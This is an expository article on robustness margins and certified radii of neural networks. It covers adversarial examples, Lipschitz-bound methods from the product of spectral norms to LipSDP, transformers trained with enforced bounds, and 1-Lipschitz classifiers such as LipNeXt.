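# Robustness margins of neural networks under input and activation perturbation

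## What it means for a network's output to be stable

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another list of numbers, such as one score for each thing the image might show. Its output is stable at a given input if small changes to that input, or to the numbers the network computes along the way, leave the output the same or nearly the same. A robustness margin measures how large a change can be before the output moves by more than a stated amount. Control engineers have long used a similar measure, the stability margin, for feedback loops. The question became pressing for neural networks around 2013, when researchers found that changes too slight for a person to see could alter the answers of accurate image classifiers.

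### Layers, activations and the size of a change

Most networks are chains of layers. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, write the activation at layer k as the vector hₖ = ρ(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), where h₀ is the input x. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights Wₖ, adds a vector bₖ and applies a simple nonlinear function ρ to every entry. A common choice for ρ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the network's decision is the class with the highest score. With only two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign gives the class.

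A perturbation can be applied to the input x or to a hidden activation hₖ. A dirty lens or an attacker can change x, which affects every later layer. Someone with access to the model's internals can instead leave x alone and add a vector to hₖ, which affects only the layers after k. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reports perturbing both and finding that perturbations of the higher layers were more useful for training than perturbations of the input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that when activations were unbounded, training on perturbed activations made them very large, so a perturbation of fixed size became small by comparison. A hidden-layer perturbation of length 5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the activation.

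The size of a perturbation δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the l-infinity norm is its largest entry, ignoring sign. Brightening every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by 0.1 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.1 and an l2 norm of √784 × 0.1 = 2.8. Changing a single pixel by 1 gives a norm of 1 in both cases. The first change is larger in l2 but smaller in l-infinity, so a radius quoted without its norm cannot be compared with other radii. Goodfellow and colleagues justify l-infinity by the limited precision of the data. Images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and a sensible classifier should not react to differences too small for the file format to record.

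### Adversarial examples

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first presented in 2013) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. The detectors used counts of about 100 keywords in each file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector, which thresholds a weighted sum of the counts. Neural networks appeared much more robust to the same attack because it followed the slope of the score downhill, and their scores were flat far from the decision boundary, so it stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards typical benign files, the attack could evade the networks too.

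Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest changes that caused errors on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. An average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them still got the right label.

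### Margin, radius and two kinds of accuracy

The prediction margin is the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. In a two-class network with one score, it is the absolute value of that score. The robustness radius at an input x is the distance, under a stated norm, from x to the nearest input on which the network's decision differs. An input on the decision boundary counts as a different decision. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the same convention.

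Papers name and define this distance differently. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) calls it the "minimum adversarial distortion". In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) measure the distance to the nearest input that the network misclassifies, so the radius is zero wherever the network is already wrong. Delattre and Cao's slides use "certified radius" for the true distance itself, while most authors reserve the term for a proven lower bound on that distance.

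A margin is measured in units of score and a radius in units of input, so you can't infer the radius from the margin unless you know how fast the score can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the scores of a ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, around one photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph but falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A second network, designed to limit how fast its scores can change, has a proven radius of about 0.24 at the same photograph.

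For outputs that aren't classes, such as a steering angle, stability usually means that the prediction stays within a chosen tolerance ε. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, look for the largest radius R such that no perturbation of l2 norm up to R moves the prediction by more than ε. R depends on ε, so anyone quoting R has to quote ε too.

The definitions above apply to a single input, but they extend to a test set once a radius is fixed. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and on which no perturbation within the radius changes the decision. At radius zero, it equals ordinary accuracy. Certified robust accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the fixed one. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right. At some radius, an attack changes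 the decision on 300 of those, and a certification method proves the decision stable on 500 others. The certified robust accuracy is then 50%, the accuracy under attack is 65%, and the robust accuracy lies between the two. The remaining 150 correctly classified images are undecided because both the attack and the proof failed on them.

### Bounds from below and from above

The same bracketing holds at each single input:

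certified radius ≤ robustness radius ≤ size of the smallest successful attack

A certificate proves that no perturbation up to some size flips the output, so the nearest flip is at least that far away. A successful attack finds a flip, so the nearest one cannot be further away than that. Researchers need both bounds because they usually cannot compute the exact distance, called the radius. *MACER* (2020) notes that finding the exact radius of a deep network is NP-hard in at least one norm, which in practice means that the computation required can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

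Estimates of robustness from attacks and from certificates can both be far off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, warns that one failed attack is not evidence of robustness, since the attack may have been weak or the slopes it relied on uninformative. The PDF detectors were an example of this. A loose certificate may fail to prove that a robust model is robust.

How far an attack's distance is from the true minimum depends on the network, and in very small networks it can be checked directly. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) took an MNIST classifier with 24 neurons in each layer and tried to make it assign ten digits to each of their nine wrong classes. They started with the smallest change that a strong attack found for each target class, then used a solver to check whether a smaller change would work, bisecting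 the interval containing the minimum until it was less than 0.001 wide. The solver finished in 38 of the 90 l-infinity trials. In those 38, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the proven minimum averaged 0.038. The attack was therefore close to the minimum on average, but in many trials the true minimum was 30 or 40% below the distance it found.

Certificates were looser in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), which examines proofs that replace the network with a simpler outer approximation. On ten MNIST digits, an attack succeeded at distances 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The two experiments suggest that on small digit classifiers, most of the gap between certified radius and attack distance comes from the proofs, but they used different networks and tiny samples.

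### The linear classifier in full

The l2 radius of a linear classifier can be computed exactly. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b and the class its sign. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ is parallel to w. To flip a positive decision, δ must lower the score by at least f(x). No δ shorter than f(x)/‖w‖₂ can do that, and the vector −f(x)w/‖w‖₂², which has exactly that length, lowers the score by f(x). The same argument applies to negative decisions, so the l2 radius is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂.

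For l-infinity, the matching inequality is |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₁‖δ‖∞, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst perturbation shifts every coordinate by the same amount in its harmful direction, and the radius is |f(x)|/‖w‖₁. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives both formulas with short proofs. The certified radius, the true radius and the size of the best attack are all equal, which is why *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes the two-class linear classifier as "already certifiable".

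If such a classifier takes a 100 × 100 greyscale image, so that d = 10,000, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, then ‖w‖₂ = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 100. At a score of 0.5, the l2 radius is 0.5 but the l-infinity radius is only 0.005. One 8-bit grey level is about 0.004, so shifting each pixel by slightly more than one level can flip the decision. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples in general arise this way, because the effects of tiny shifts on the score add up over all the inputs, while the l-infinity norm of the perturbation does not grow with the number of inputs.

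A random perturbation of l2 length η shifts the score by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation η‖w‖₂/√d, because a random vector in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along any chosen direction. In the example, √d is 100, so a random perturbation of length 0.5 typically moves the score by 0.005, although the same length is enough to flip the decision in the worst direction. The length must reach 50, or √d times the radius, for the typical shift to equal the score, and even then only about one draw in six flips the decision. If flips in 1% of draws are acceptable, the length can be about 21.5, or 43 times the radius.

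Fawzi and colleagues proved the general statement in their 2015 paper. If p is the acceptable chance of a flip and is below 1/12, the length of random noise a linear classifier can tolerate is, on average over the data, between √d/√(2 ln(2/p)) and √d/√(1−12p) times the worst-case radius. At p = 1%, the range is 0.31√d to 1.07√d. They also measured both quantities for a linear classifier separating handwritten 4s from 5s, on images scaled to length 1. The average worst-case radius was 0.08, and the classifier tolerated random noise of length 0.97, nearly as long as the image itself.

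According to Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, the factor carries over to nonlinear networks if their decision boundaries are flat enough near the input. They also find that an attacker who can search only a random subspace of m dimensions needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the worst-case radius. If m is 1% of d, the perturbation is about ten times the radius, which may still be too small to notice in an image. Noise tests therefore provide very little information about the radius, because a classifier can pass them easily even when the input is close to a boundary in one particular direction.

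### Stable is not correct, and robust is not certifiable

A constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, has an infinite radius everywhere and is useless. A classifier can also be perfectly accurate but have a small radius, as an example in the 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues shows. The task is to tell images of a vertical line from images of a horizontal one, where the vertical images are also very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier that uses only brightness, by summing the pixels, and a quadratic classifier that responds to the line's orientation both label every image correctly, so their test accuracy is the same. On 2 × 2 images with a brightness offset of 0.05 per pixel, however, the linear classifier has a radius of 0.1 and the quadratic classifier has a radius of about 0.71.

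A certificate has the same limit. Brau and colleagues point out that it establishes only that a prediction is stable, so if the model is confidently wrong at x, it stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. This is why both robust accuracies count only inputs that the network classifies correctly.

Robustness is distinct from certifiability. A model trained with heavy data augmentation may be very hard to fool, yet there may be no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because its robustness radius takes one division to compute, but that radius may be only 0.005.

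### A two-neuron network

The smallest network that shows how nonlinearity breaks the linear formula has one input and two ReLU neurons:

s(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1) − 0.5

The class is the sign of the score s. When x is below 0, both neurons output zero and the score is −0.5. Between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is active and the score is x − 0.5. Above 1, both neurons are active and their increases cancel, so the score stays at 0.5.

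At x = 3 the activation is (3, 2) and the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the prediction margin is 0.5. Increasing x never changes the decision. As x decreases, the score stays at 0.5 until x = 1, then falls to zero at x = 0.5. The robustness radius is therefore 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, which is the same in every norm because there is only one input.

The linear recipe, score divided by slope, fails at x = 3. The slope there is zero, so the recipe gives an infinite radius, and an attack that follows the slope has no direction to follow, as happened with the PDF detectors. A valid bound must account for the steepest slope the input might cross on its way to the boundary, which here is the climb between 0 and 1. The Lipschitz constant accounts for the steepest slope of a whole network. It is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input.

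## Lipschitz bounds on trained networks, from AlexNet to a transformer

Dividing a prediction margin by a Lipschitz bound gives a certified radius. In a two-class network with a single score s, the decision cannot change until the score has moved by at least |s|. If L is a proven upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, moving the score that far requires an input change of at least |s|/L, so |s|/L is a certified radius. With several classes and the l2 norm, the radius is the margin divided by √2 × L, because the gap between two scores can change by up to √2 times the length of the change in the score vector.

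According to Brau and colleagues, every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. Its value isn't known from ordinary training, so it has to be bounded afterwards, and overestimating it reduces the certified radius by the same factor.

### Multiplying the layers

Szegedy and colleagues published the simplest bound in the same paper that named adversarial examples. When the input to a layer changes by r, the vector Wx + b changes by Wr. The spectral norm ‖W‖, which is the largest singular value of W, is the most by which W can stretch any vector. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the whole layer stretches a change by at most ‖W‖. In a chain of K layers the factors multiply:

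L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) computed the operator norm of each layer of AlexNet, the eight-layer image classifier that had made deep learning popular in computer vision a year earlier. The matrix of a convolutional layer is too large to write out, so the paper used a Fourier transform to split it into one small matrix per spatial frequency and took the largest of their norms. The five convolutional layers had norms of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the three fully connected layers had norms of 3.12, 4 and 4.

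The eight values multiply to about 790,000, and AlexNet's contrast-normalization layers would need a further factor. With a prediction margin of 10, this product certifies an l2 radius of about 0.000009, far less than one grey level in one pixel on any usual scale. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large bound doesn't show that an adversarial example exists, although a small bound guarantees that none lies nearby.

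Later calculations gave very different upper bounds, partly because researchers used different trained copies of the network. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, obtained a product of 36 million for AlexNet. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports about 2,500 for another copy and 9.7 × 10^12 for GoogLeNet, a deeper classifier. It also reports the largest ratio of output change to input change found among sampled inputs, which was 0.007 for AlexNet and 0.05 for GoogLeNet. Sampling can miss the steepest place, so these ratios are only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. The paper's upper and lower bounds differ by more than five orders of magnitude for AlexNet and about fourteen for GoogLeNet.

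### Why the product is too large

The product would be exact only if a single perturbation could line up with the direction each layer stretches most. In the running example, s(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1) − 0.5, the first layer feeds x to both neurons, so any change in x becomes a change along (1, 1), stretched by √2. The output layer subtracts one neuron from the other. Its spectral norm is also √2, but it stretches by that much only along (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1).

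The product bound is therefore √2 × √2 = 2, while the true constant is 1, the slope between x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 3, where the score is 0.5, the product bound certifies a radius of 0.25 and the true constant certifies 0.5. The actual robustness radius is 2.5. Even the exact Lipschitz constant underestimates the radius by a factor of five here, because the certificate applies the steepest slope to the whole distance from x = 3, and the score is flat over most of that distance.

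Scaman and Virmaux worked out how much a network loses at each junction between layers. The slope of a ReLU network at a given input is the matrix

W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} … D₁ W₁

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm this matrix takes over all inputs. The D matrices can rotate a vector only by deleting entries, which is a poor way of turning one layer's favourite output direction into the next layer's favourite input direction. In the running example the best overlap they can achieve is 1/2, which accounts for the whole difference between 2 and 1. If the directions are random and the layers wide, the overlap tends to 1/π. With five linear layers there are four junctions, and the product is then about π⁴, or nearly 100, times too large.

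That figure assumes that one direction dominates each layer. Trained layers usually stretch several directions by similar amounts, so correcting for the misalignment saves less. The total error can still be much larger than a factor of 100. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, small enough to measure the true constant closely by searching a grid of inputs. As depth increased from 4 to 10 layers, the product rose from 33 to 19,248, while the constant found by grid search rose from 6.6 to 17.1. The product was about 5 times too large at 4 layers and over 1,100 times too large at 10.

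### The exact constant is hard to compute

Checking every pattern of active and inactive neurons would give the exact Lipschitz constant, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. Their proof encodes a known NP-hard problem, maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube, in the two weight matrices, so a fast method for computing Lipschitz constants would also solve that problem. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) surveys the exact methods, which include mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound search. All of them take exponential time in the worst case.

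Scaman and Virmaux's compromise, SeqLip, treats each junction separately. It allows any pattern of active neurons at that junction, whether or not an input could produce it, and finds the pattern that best aligns the neighbouring layers. On the ten-layer network this cut the bound from 19,248 to 2,463, still 144 times the constant found on the grid. For layers of more than about 20 neurons, trying every pattern is too slow, so SeqLip uses a greedy search. On AlexNet, the greedy version with only the 200 largest singular values of each layer gave 5.45 million, compared with 36 million before. The lower figure isn't a proven bound, because the greedy search can miss the best-aligned pattern and return a value that is too low.

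### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, kept one fact about each neuron and threw away the rest. If the input to a ReLU changes by u, its output changes by some amount p between 0 and u, so the product p(u − p) is never negative. Their method, LipSDP, looks for non-negative weights λᵢ, one per neuron, that make

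L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 2 Σ λᵢ pᵢ(uᵢ − pᵢ)

true for every input change Δx and all values of the pᵢ, including values the real network could never produce. In the real network the right-hand side is at least zero, so the output change ‖Δf‖ is at most L‖Δx‖. An inequality between quadratic expressions like this one holds everywhere exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest L that satisfies such a condition is a semidefinite programme, a kind of convex problem for which reliable solvers exist.

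The running example is small enough to do by hand. If x changes by d, both neurons' inputs change by d. Call the changes in their outputs p and q, so the score changes by p − q. Setting both weights to 1 and L to 1, the left side minus the right side is

d² − (p − q)² − 2p(d − p) − 2q(d − q) = (d − p − q)²

which is a square and cannot be negative. LipSDP therefore recovers the true constant of 1. It does so without using the biases, which never enter the calculation, so the same proof covers every network with these weights wherever its neurons switch on.

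In experiments on five-hidden-layer MNIST classifiers, Fazlyab and colleagues got tighter bounds than SeqLip did. They also found that two training methods meant to improve robustness lowered the bound. Computing time rose steeply with the number of neurons. With one weight per neuron, a network with a single hidden layer took 5 seconds at 500 neurons and 12 minutes at 3,000. For the largest network they tried, which had 50,000 neurons in 500 layers, they split the network into five-layer blocks, bounded each block and multiplied the results. This also took about 12 minutes, but multiplying reintroduces the misalignment error wherever two blocks meet.

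They also proposed a version with extra weights for pairs of neurons, which they described as the most accurate but which became impractical even for modestly large networks. A worse problem is that other researchers have found counterexamples to it, according to *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), which uses one weight per neuron for that reason.

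Most later work tries to reduce the computation LipSDP needs for deep networks. Its matrix links each layer only to its neighbours, and *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses that structure to replace one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, without losing accuracy. ECLipsE, a 2024 algorithm, goes through the layers one at a time, so its running time grows linearly with depth. Its memory use does not grow with depth, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no solver because it picks the weights λᵢ by a formula.

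Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the product of spectral norms is also a LipSDP solution, but with badly chosen weights. ECLipsE-Fast is another solution, and they extended its formula with a constant c for each layer that can take any value between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-Fast sets c to 1. On the running example, the extended formula gives √(2/c), which is 1.41 at c = 1 and approaches the true value of 1 as c approaches 2. No general rule gives the best c, but every choice gives a valid bound, so one can compute several and keep the smallest.

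These methods have made good bounds practical to compute for deeper networks, but the bounds are still not useful for classifiers trained without regard to Lipschitz constants. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, still call numerical bounds on standard pretrained networks "vacuous". Brau and colleagues add that a tighter estimate can't create robustness, because ordinary training doesn't push the decision boundary away from the data. They prefer to build the network from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that the product of the constants is also 1.

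### Bounds that hold only near one input

To certify a radius around one input, a Lipschitz constant only has to hold on a ball of at least that radius around the input. Inside a small ball, many neurons cannot switch between active and inactive, so their slopes are fixed at 1 if they are active and 0 if they are inactive. Only the neurons that might switch need the full range of slopes from 0 to 1.

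In the running example, both neurons stay active at every input within 2 of x = 3. Their slopes cancel, so the local constant on that interval is 0 and the score cannot change there. This certifies a radius of 2. A slightly larger ball includes some of the inputs between x = 0 and x = 1, where the score climbs. The local constant then jumps to 1, and the simple division again certifies only 0.5. Adding the 2 from the flat stretch to the 0.5 from the climb gives the exact radius of 2.5.

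| Method, at x = 3 | Lipschitz bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 2 | 0.25 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| LipSDP | 1 | 0.5 |
| Local bound on a ball of radius 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robustness radius | – | 2.5 |

Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, took this approach to AlexNet and to VGG-16, a larger image classifier. By tracking which entries of each layer were zero, they proved larger lower bounds on the smallest adversarial perturbation than any previously proved for networks of that size. The advantage of local bounds shrinks as the ball grows. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) reports that, in simulations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AlexNet classifiers, local bounds increase with the size of the perturbation and, for a single layer, approach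 the ordinary spectral norm.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) combined local slopes with their earlier ECLipsE algorithm in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. Their method bounds how far each neuron's input can move within the ball, narrows the neuron's range of slopes accordingly and passes the result to the next layer. Its running time is again proportional to depth. On very small balls, the proven bound came close to the norm of the network's derivative at the centre, which is about as low as a valid bound can go.

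The derivative takes much less computation, but it isn't a certificate, as the zero slope at x = 3 shows. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in practice when they tried to detect adversarial inputs to pretrained classifiers. An adversarial input within ε of a correctly classified image must also lie within ε of a decision boundary, so a Lipschitz bound limits how large its margin can be. A detector can then refuse every input with a margin below that limit. Since they had no usable global bound, they estimated the Lipschitz constant from nearby points, and on some inputs the estimate was too low to support a guarantee.

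On a standard VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the detectors rejected every attack tested, but the formal guarantee covered only 62 to 82% of those attacks. False alarms were a larger problem. At ε = 0.5, one version of the detector rejected 93.6% of clean images, and adversarially training the classifier reduced this to 32.2%.

### Self-attention has no global constant

The product bound fails completely for self-attention, a component of transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer represents each piece of text, or token, as a vector. A self-attention layer multiplies these vectors by learned matrices, then replaces each one with a weighted average of the results. To get the weights, the layer takes dot products between tokens and applies a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1.

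The problem appears even with three single-number tokens, 0, t and −t, and every learned matrix set to 1. The first token's dot product with every token is zero, so all three attention weights are 1/3 and its output is the average, 0. If the first token moves from 0 to a small value δ, its dot products become roughly 0, δt and −δt. Weight shifts towards t and away from −t, and the output moves by about δ(1 + 2t²)/3. The amplification is 67 when t is 10 and 6,667 when t is 100, and it grows without limit as t increases, so no finite L holds for all inputs.

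The t² comes from the spread of the tokens being averaged. In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), the derivative for vectors of any dimension contains the same term as a weighted covariance of all the token vectors. Hyunjik Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that the constant is finite when the inputs lie within a ball of fixed radius, and that real inputs do, because a model has only finitely many of them. In a deep transformer, however, the inputs to an attention layer are the activations of the layer before, so bounding the whole model requires first bounding the size of the activations at every layer.

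### A transformer trained to have a bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) constrained a transformer's Lipschitz bound during training. They first changed the architecture. They removed layer normalization, which rescales activations, and divided the dot products in attention by the vector dimension d instead of the usual √d. They also rescaled the activation function so that its slope never exceeds 1. A standard transformer adds each block's full output to the residual stream, so a block that copied its input would double the stream. Newhouse and colleagues replaced this sum with a weighted average. With 24 blocks, each update adds 23/24 of the old stream to 1/24 of the block's output.

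They then capped the norm of the weight matrices after every training step. The simplest method, spectral normalization, shrinks a whole matrix until its largest singular value meets the cap. Another, which they call spectral soft cap, applies a polynomial that reduces the large singular values and leaves the small ones nearly unchanged. They prove that this method maintains the cap when the optimizer is Muon, because a Muon update has a known maximum spectral norm and they can calculate how strong the polynomial must be to offset it. Updates from AdamW, the more common optimizer, have no such limit. Over some 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and small transformers, Muon reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Muon also produced a CIFAR-10 classifier with a bound of 15 that resisted attacks better than an equally accurate one with a bound of 7,619.

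Calculating the bound takes two passes through the network. The first computes the largest size the activations could reach at each layer. The second multiplies the layers' amplification factors, using those sizes to calculate the factors for attention. Size here means the largest root-mean-square value of a token's vector over all positions, so the results are not directly comparable with the l2 bounds for AlexNet.

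The method worked well at small scale. A 2-million-parameter transformer trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text, starting from a benchmark whose record-holding model predicts 39.4% of tokens correctly on held-out text:

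| Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Validation accuracy | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8, spectral soft cap | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| 8, spectral normalization | 10^134 | 36.2% | 103 |
| 16, spectral normalization | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted little more than half as many tokens correctly as the baseline. Matching the baseline took a weight-norm cap of 16 and four times as much training text, and the resulting bound was 10^264. Spectral normalization also let the weight norms slightly exceed their cap. It relied on a quick approximation, and the norms ended up about 10% too high, so a valid bound has to use the measured norms rather than the cap.

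Most of the 264 orders of magnitude come from the interaction between the two passes. With a cap of 16, the two weight matrices in an ordinary (non-attention) block can together multiply the size of their input by 16 × 16/1.1289, or about 227. After the averaging with weight 1/24, the stream could still grow roughly tenfold. The model has twelve such blocks, which alone would allow growth by a factor of over 10^12. The bound for an attention layer multiplies two of these activation sizes, so each layer's factor is far larger than the one before, and the exponent of the final bound grows roughly with the square of the depth. With a cap of 1, neither kind of block can enlarge the activations.

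A Lipschitz bound of 10^264 is useless as a certificate, because dividing any realistic margin by it gives a radius far smaller than the rounding error in the model's arithmetic.

The bound also does not describe what the model does on real text. Across a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation entry was 160, while the first pass had to allow for sizes in the trillions. The unconstrained baseline reached 148,480 on the same test. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case, which is clearly right for the size of its activations. Small activations are weaker evidence about sensitivity, because a function can stay between −160 and 160 and still be very steep in places, as any image classifier with bounded outputs and adversarial examples shows. The measurement rules out the runaway growth that produced the exponent, but the model's true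 Lipschitz constant could still be anywhere from modest to very large. Newhouse and colleagues left tighter methods such as LipSDP for future work.

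## LipNeXt, an image classifier built with a known Lipschitz constant

Designers can fix a network's Lipschitz bound at 1 before training by using only layers whose Lipschitz constants are at most 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes image classifiers built this way with up to 2 billion parameters.

The choice of layers matters even when the function stays the same. Another formula for the running example is

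s(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) − 0.5

Every weight in this version is 1 or −1, so the product bound is 1, compared with 2 for the original pair of neurons. At x = 3, the certified radius from the product bound doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Rearranging the layers cannot raise this radius further, because the function's true Lipschitz constant is 1.

### From margin to radius

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, y the winning class and M the prediction margin, and let L be a Lipschitz bound on F under the l2 norm. For any other class j, the gap between the two scores is the dot product of F(x) with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2. A perturbation δ changes F by a vector of length at most L‖δ‖, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it changes the gap by at most √2 × L‖δ‖. The gap starts at M or more, so no rival can catch up while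 ‖δ‖ is below

M / (L√2)

which is the certified radius. The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the perturbation lowers the winner and raises the runner-up by equal amounts. Under the l-infinity norm the divisor is 2L, because one score can fall by the full L‖δ‖ while another rises by the same amount.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network (one with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1) gives three classes the scores 0.62, 0.31 and −0.05. The margin between the top two scores is 0.31, so the certified radius is 0.31/√2, or about 0.22. Papers on CIFAR-10 usually report certified accuracy at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. These radii require margins of about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, so this prediction is certified only at the smallest radius.

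These margins are much smaller than those of ordinary networks. The ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues plotted lost its margin of 10.2 within a distance of about 0.07, so the gap between its top scores fell by an average of about 146 per unit of distance. This puts the network's Lipschitz constant above 100. For the 1-Lipschitz network in the same comparison, a margin of 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet-56's, was enough to certify a radius of 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ResNet-56 failed.

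The certificate equals the true radius only if the gap shrinks at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks, called signed distance classifiers, that are designed to come close to this. The score of such a classifier has a slope of exactly 1, so it measures the distance to the boundary. In other 1-Lipschitz networks, the certificate is usually smaller than the true radius.

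Computing the certificate takes almost no time, since the network has already produced the scores. Massena and colleagues extended the method to segmentation networks, which label every pixel. They certified street scenes of 1024 × 1024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds each, about 600 times faster than with randomized smoothing, which runs the network on many noisy copies of the input.

### Three ways to make a layer 1-Lipschitz

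A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if its largest singular value is at most 1. Dividing the weights by their spectral norm achieves this, but the smaller singular values then stay below 1, and many such layers in sequence shrink most input changes almost to nothing. *LipSSD* (2026) describes a 1-Lipschitz object detector that keeps all the singular values close to 1 because small ones weaken the gradients needed for training. Most designs therefore aim for orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. Such a matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length.

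Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint. The oldest method adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which is zero only when W is orthogonal. With the right step size, a gradient step on this penalty moves each singular value σ to σ + σ(1 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.8 goes to 0.944 and then to 0.995. But the classification loss also moves the weights away from orthogonality, and each update has time for only a few penalty steps. The matrices therefore end up nearly orthogonal, which is not enough for a strict Lipschitz bound of 1.

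A parameterization removes that problem. The optimizer adjusts a free matrix θ, and the layer applies a function of θ that is orthogonal for every θ. The Cayley transform, for example, sets A = θ − θᵀ and computes (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. If θ is a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.5 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, the result has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Changing the 0.5 changes the angle, but the result is still a rotation.

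Training has to compute the Cayley transform and differentiate through it at every step. Convolutions add further computation. A Fourier transform splits the convolution into one matrix per spatial frequency, and the Cayley transform makes each matrix orthogonal. The layer then has to convert its input to frequencies and convert the result back every time it runs, even after training.

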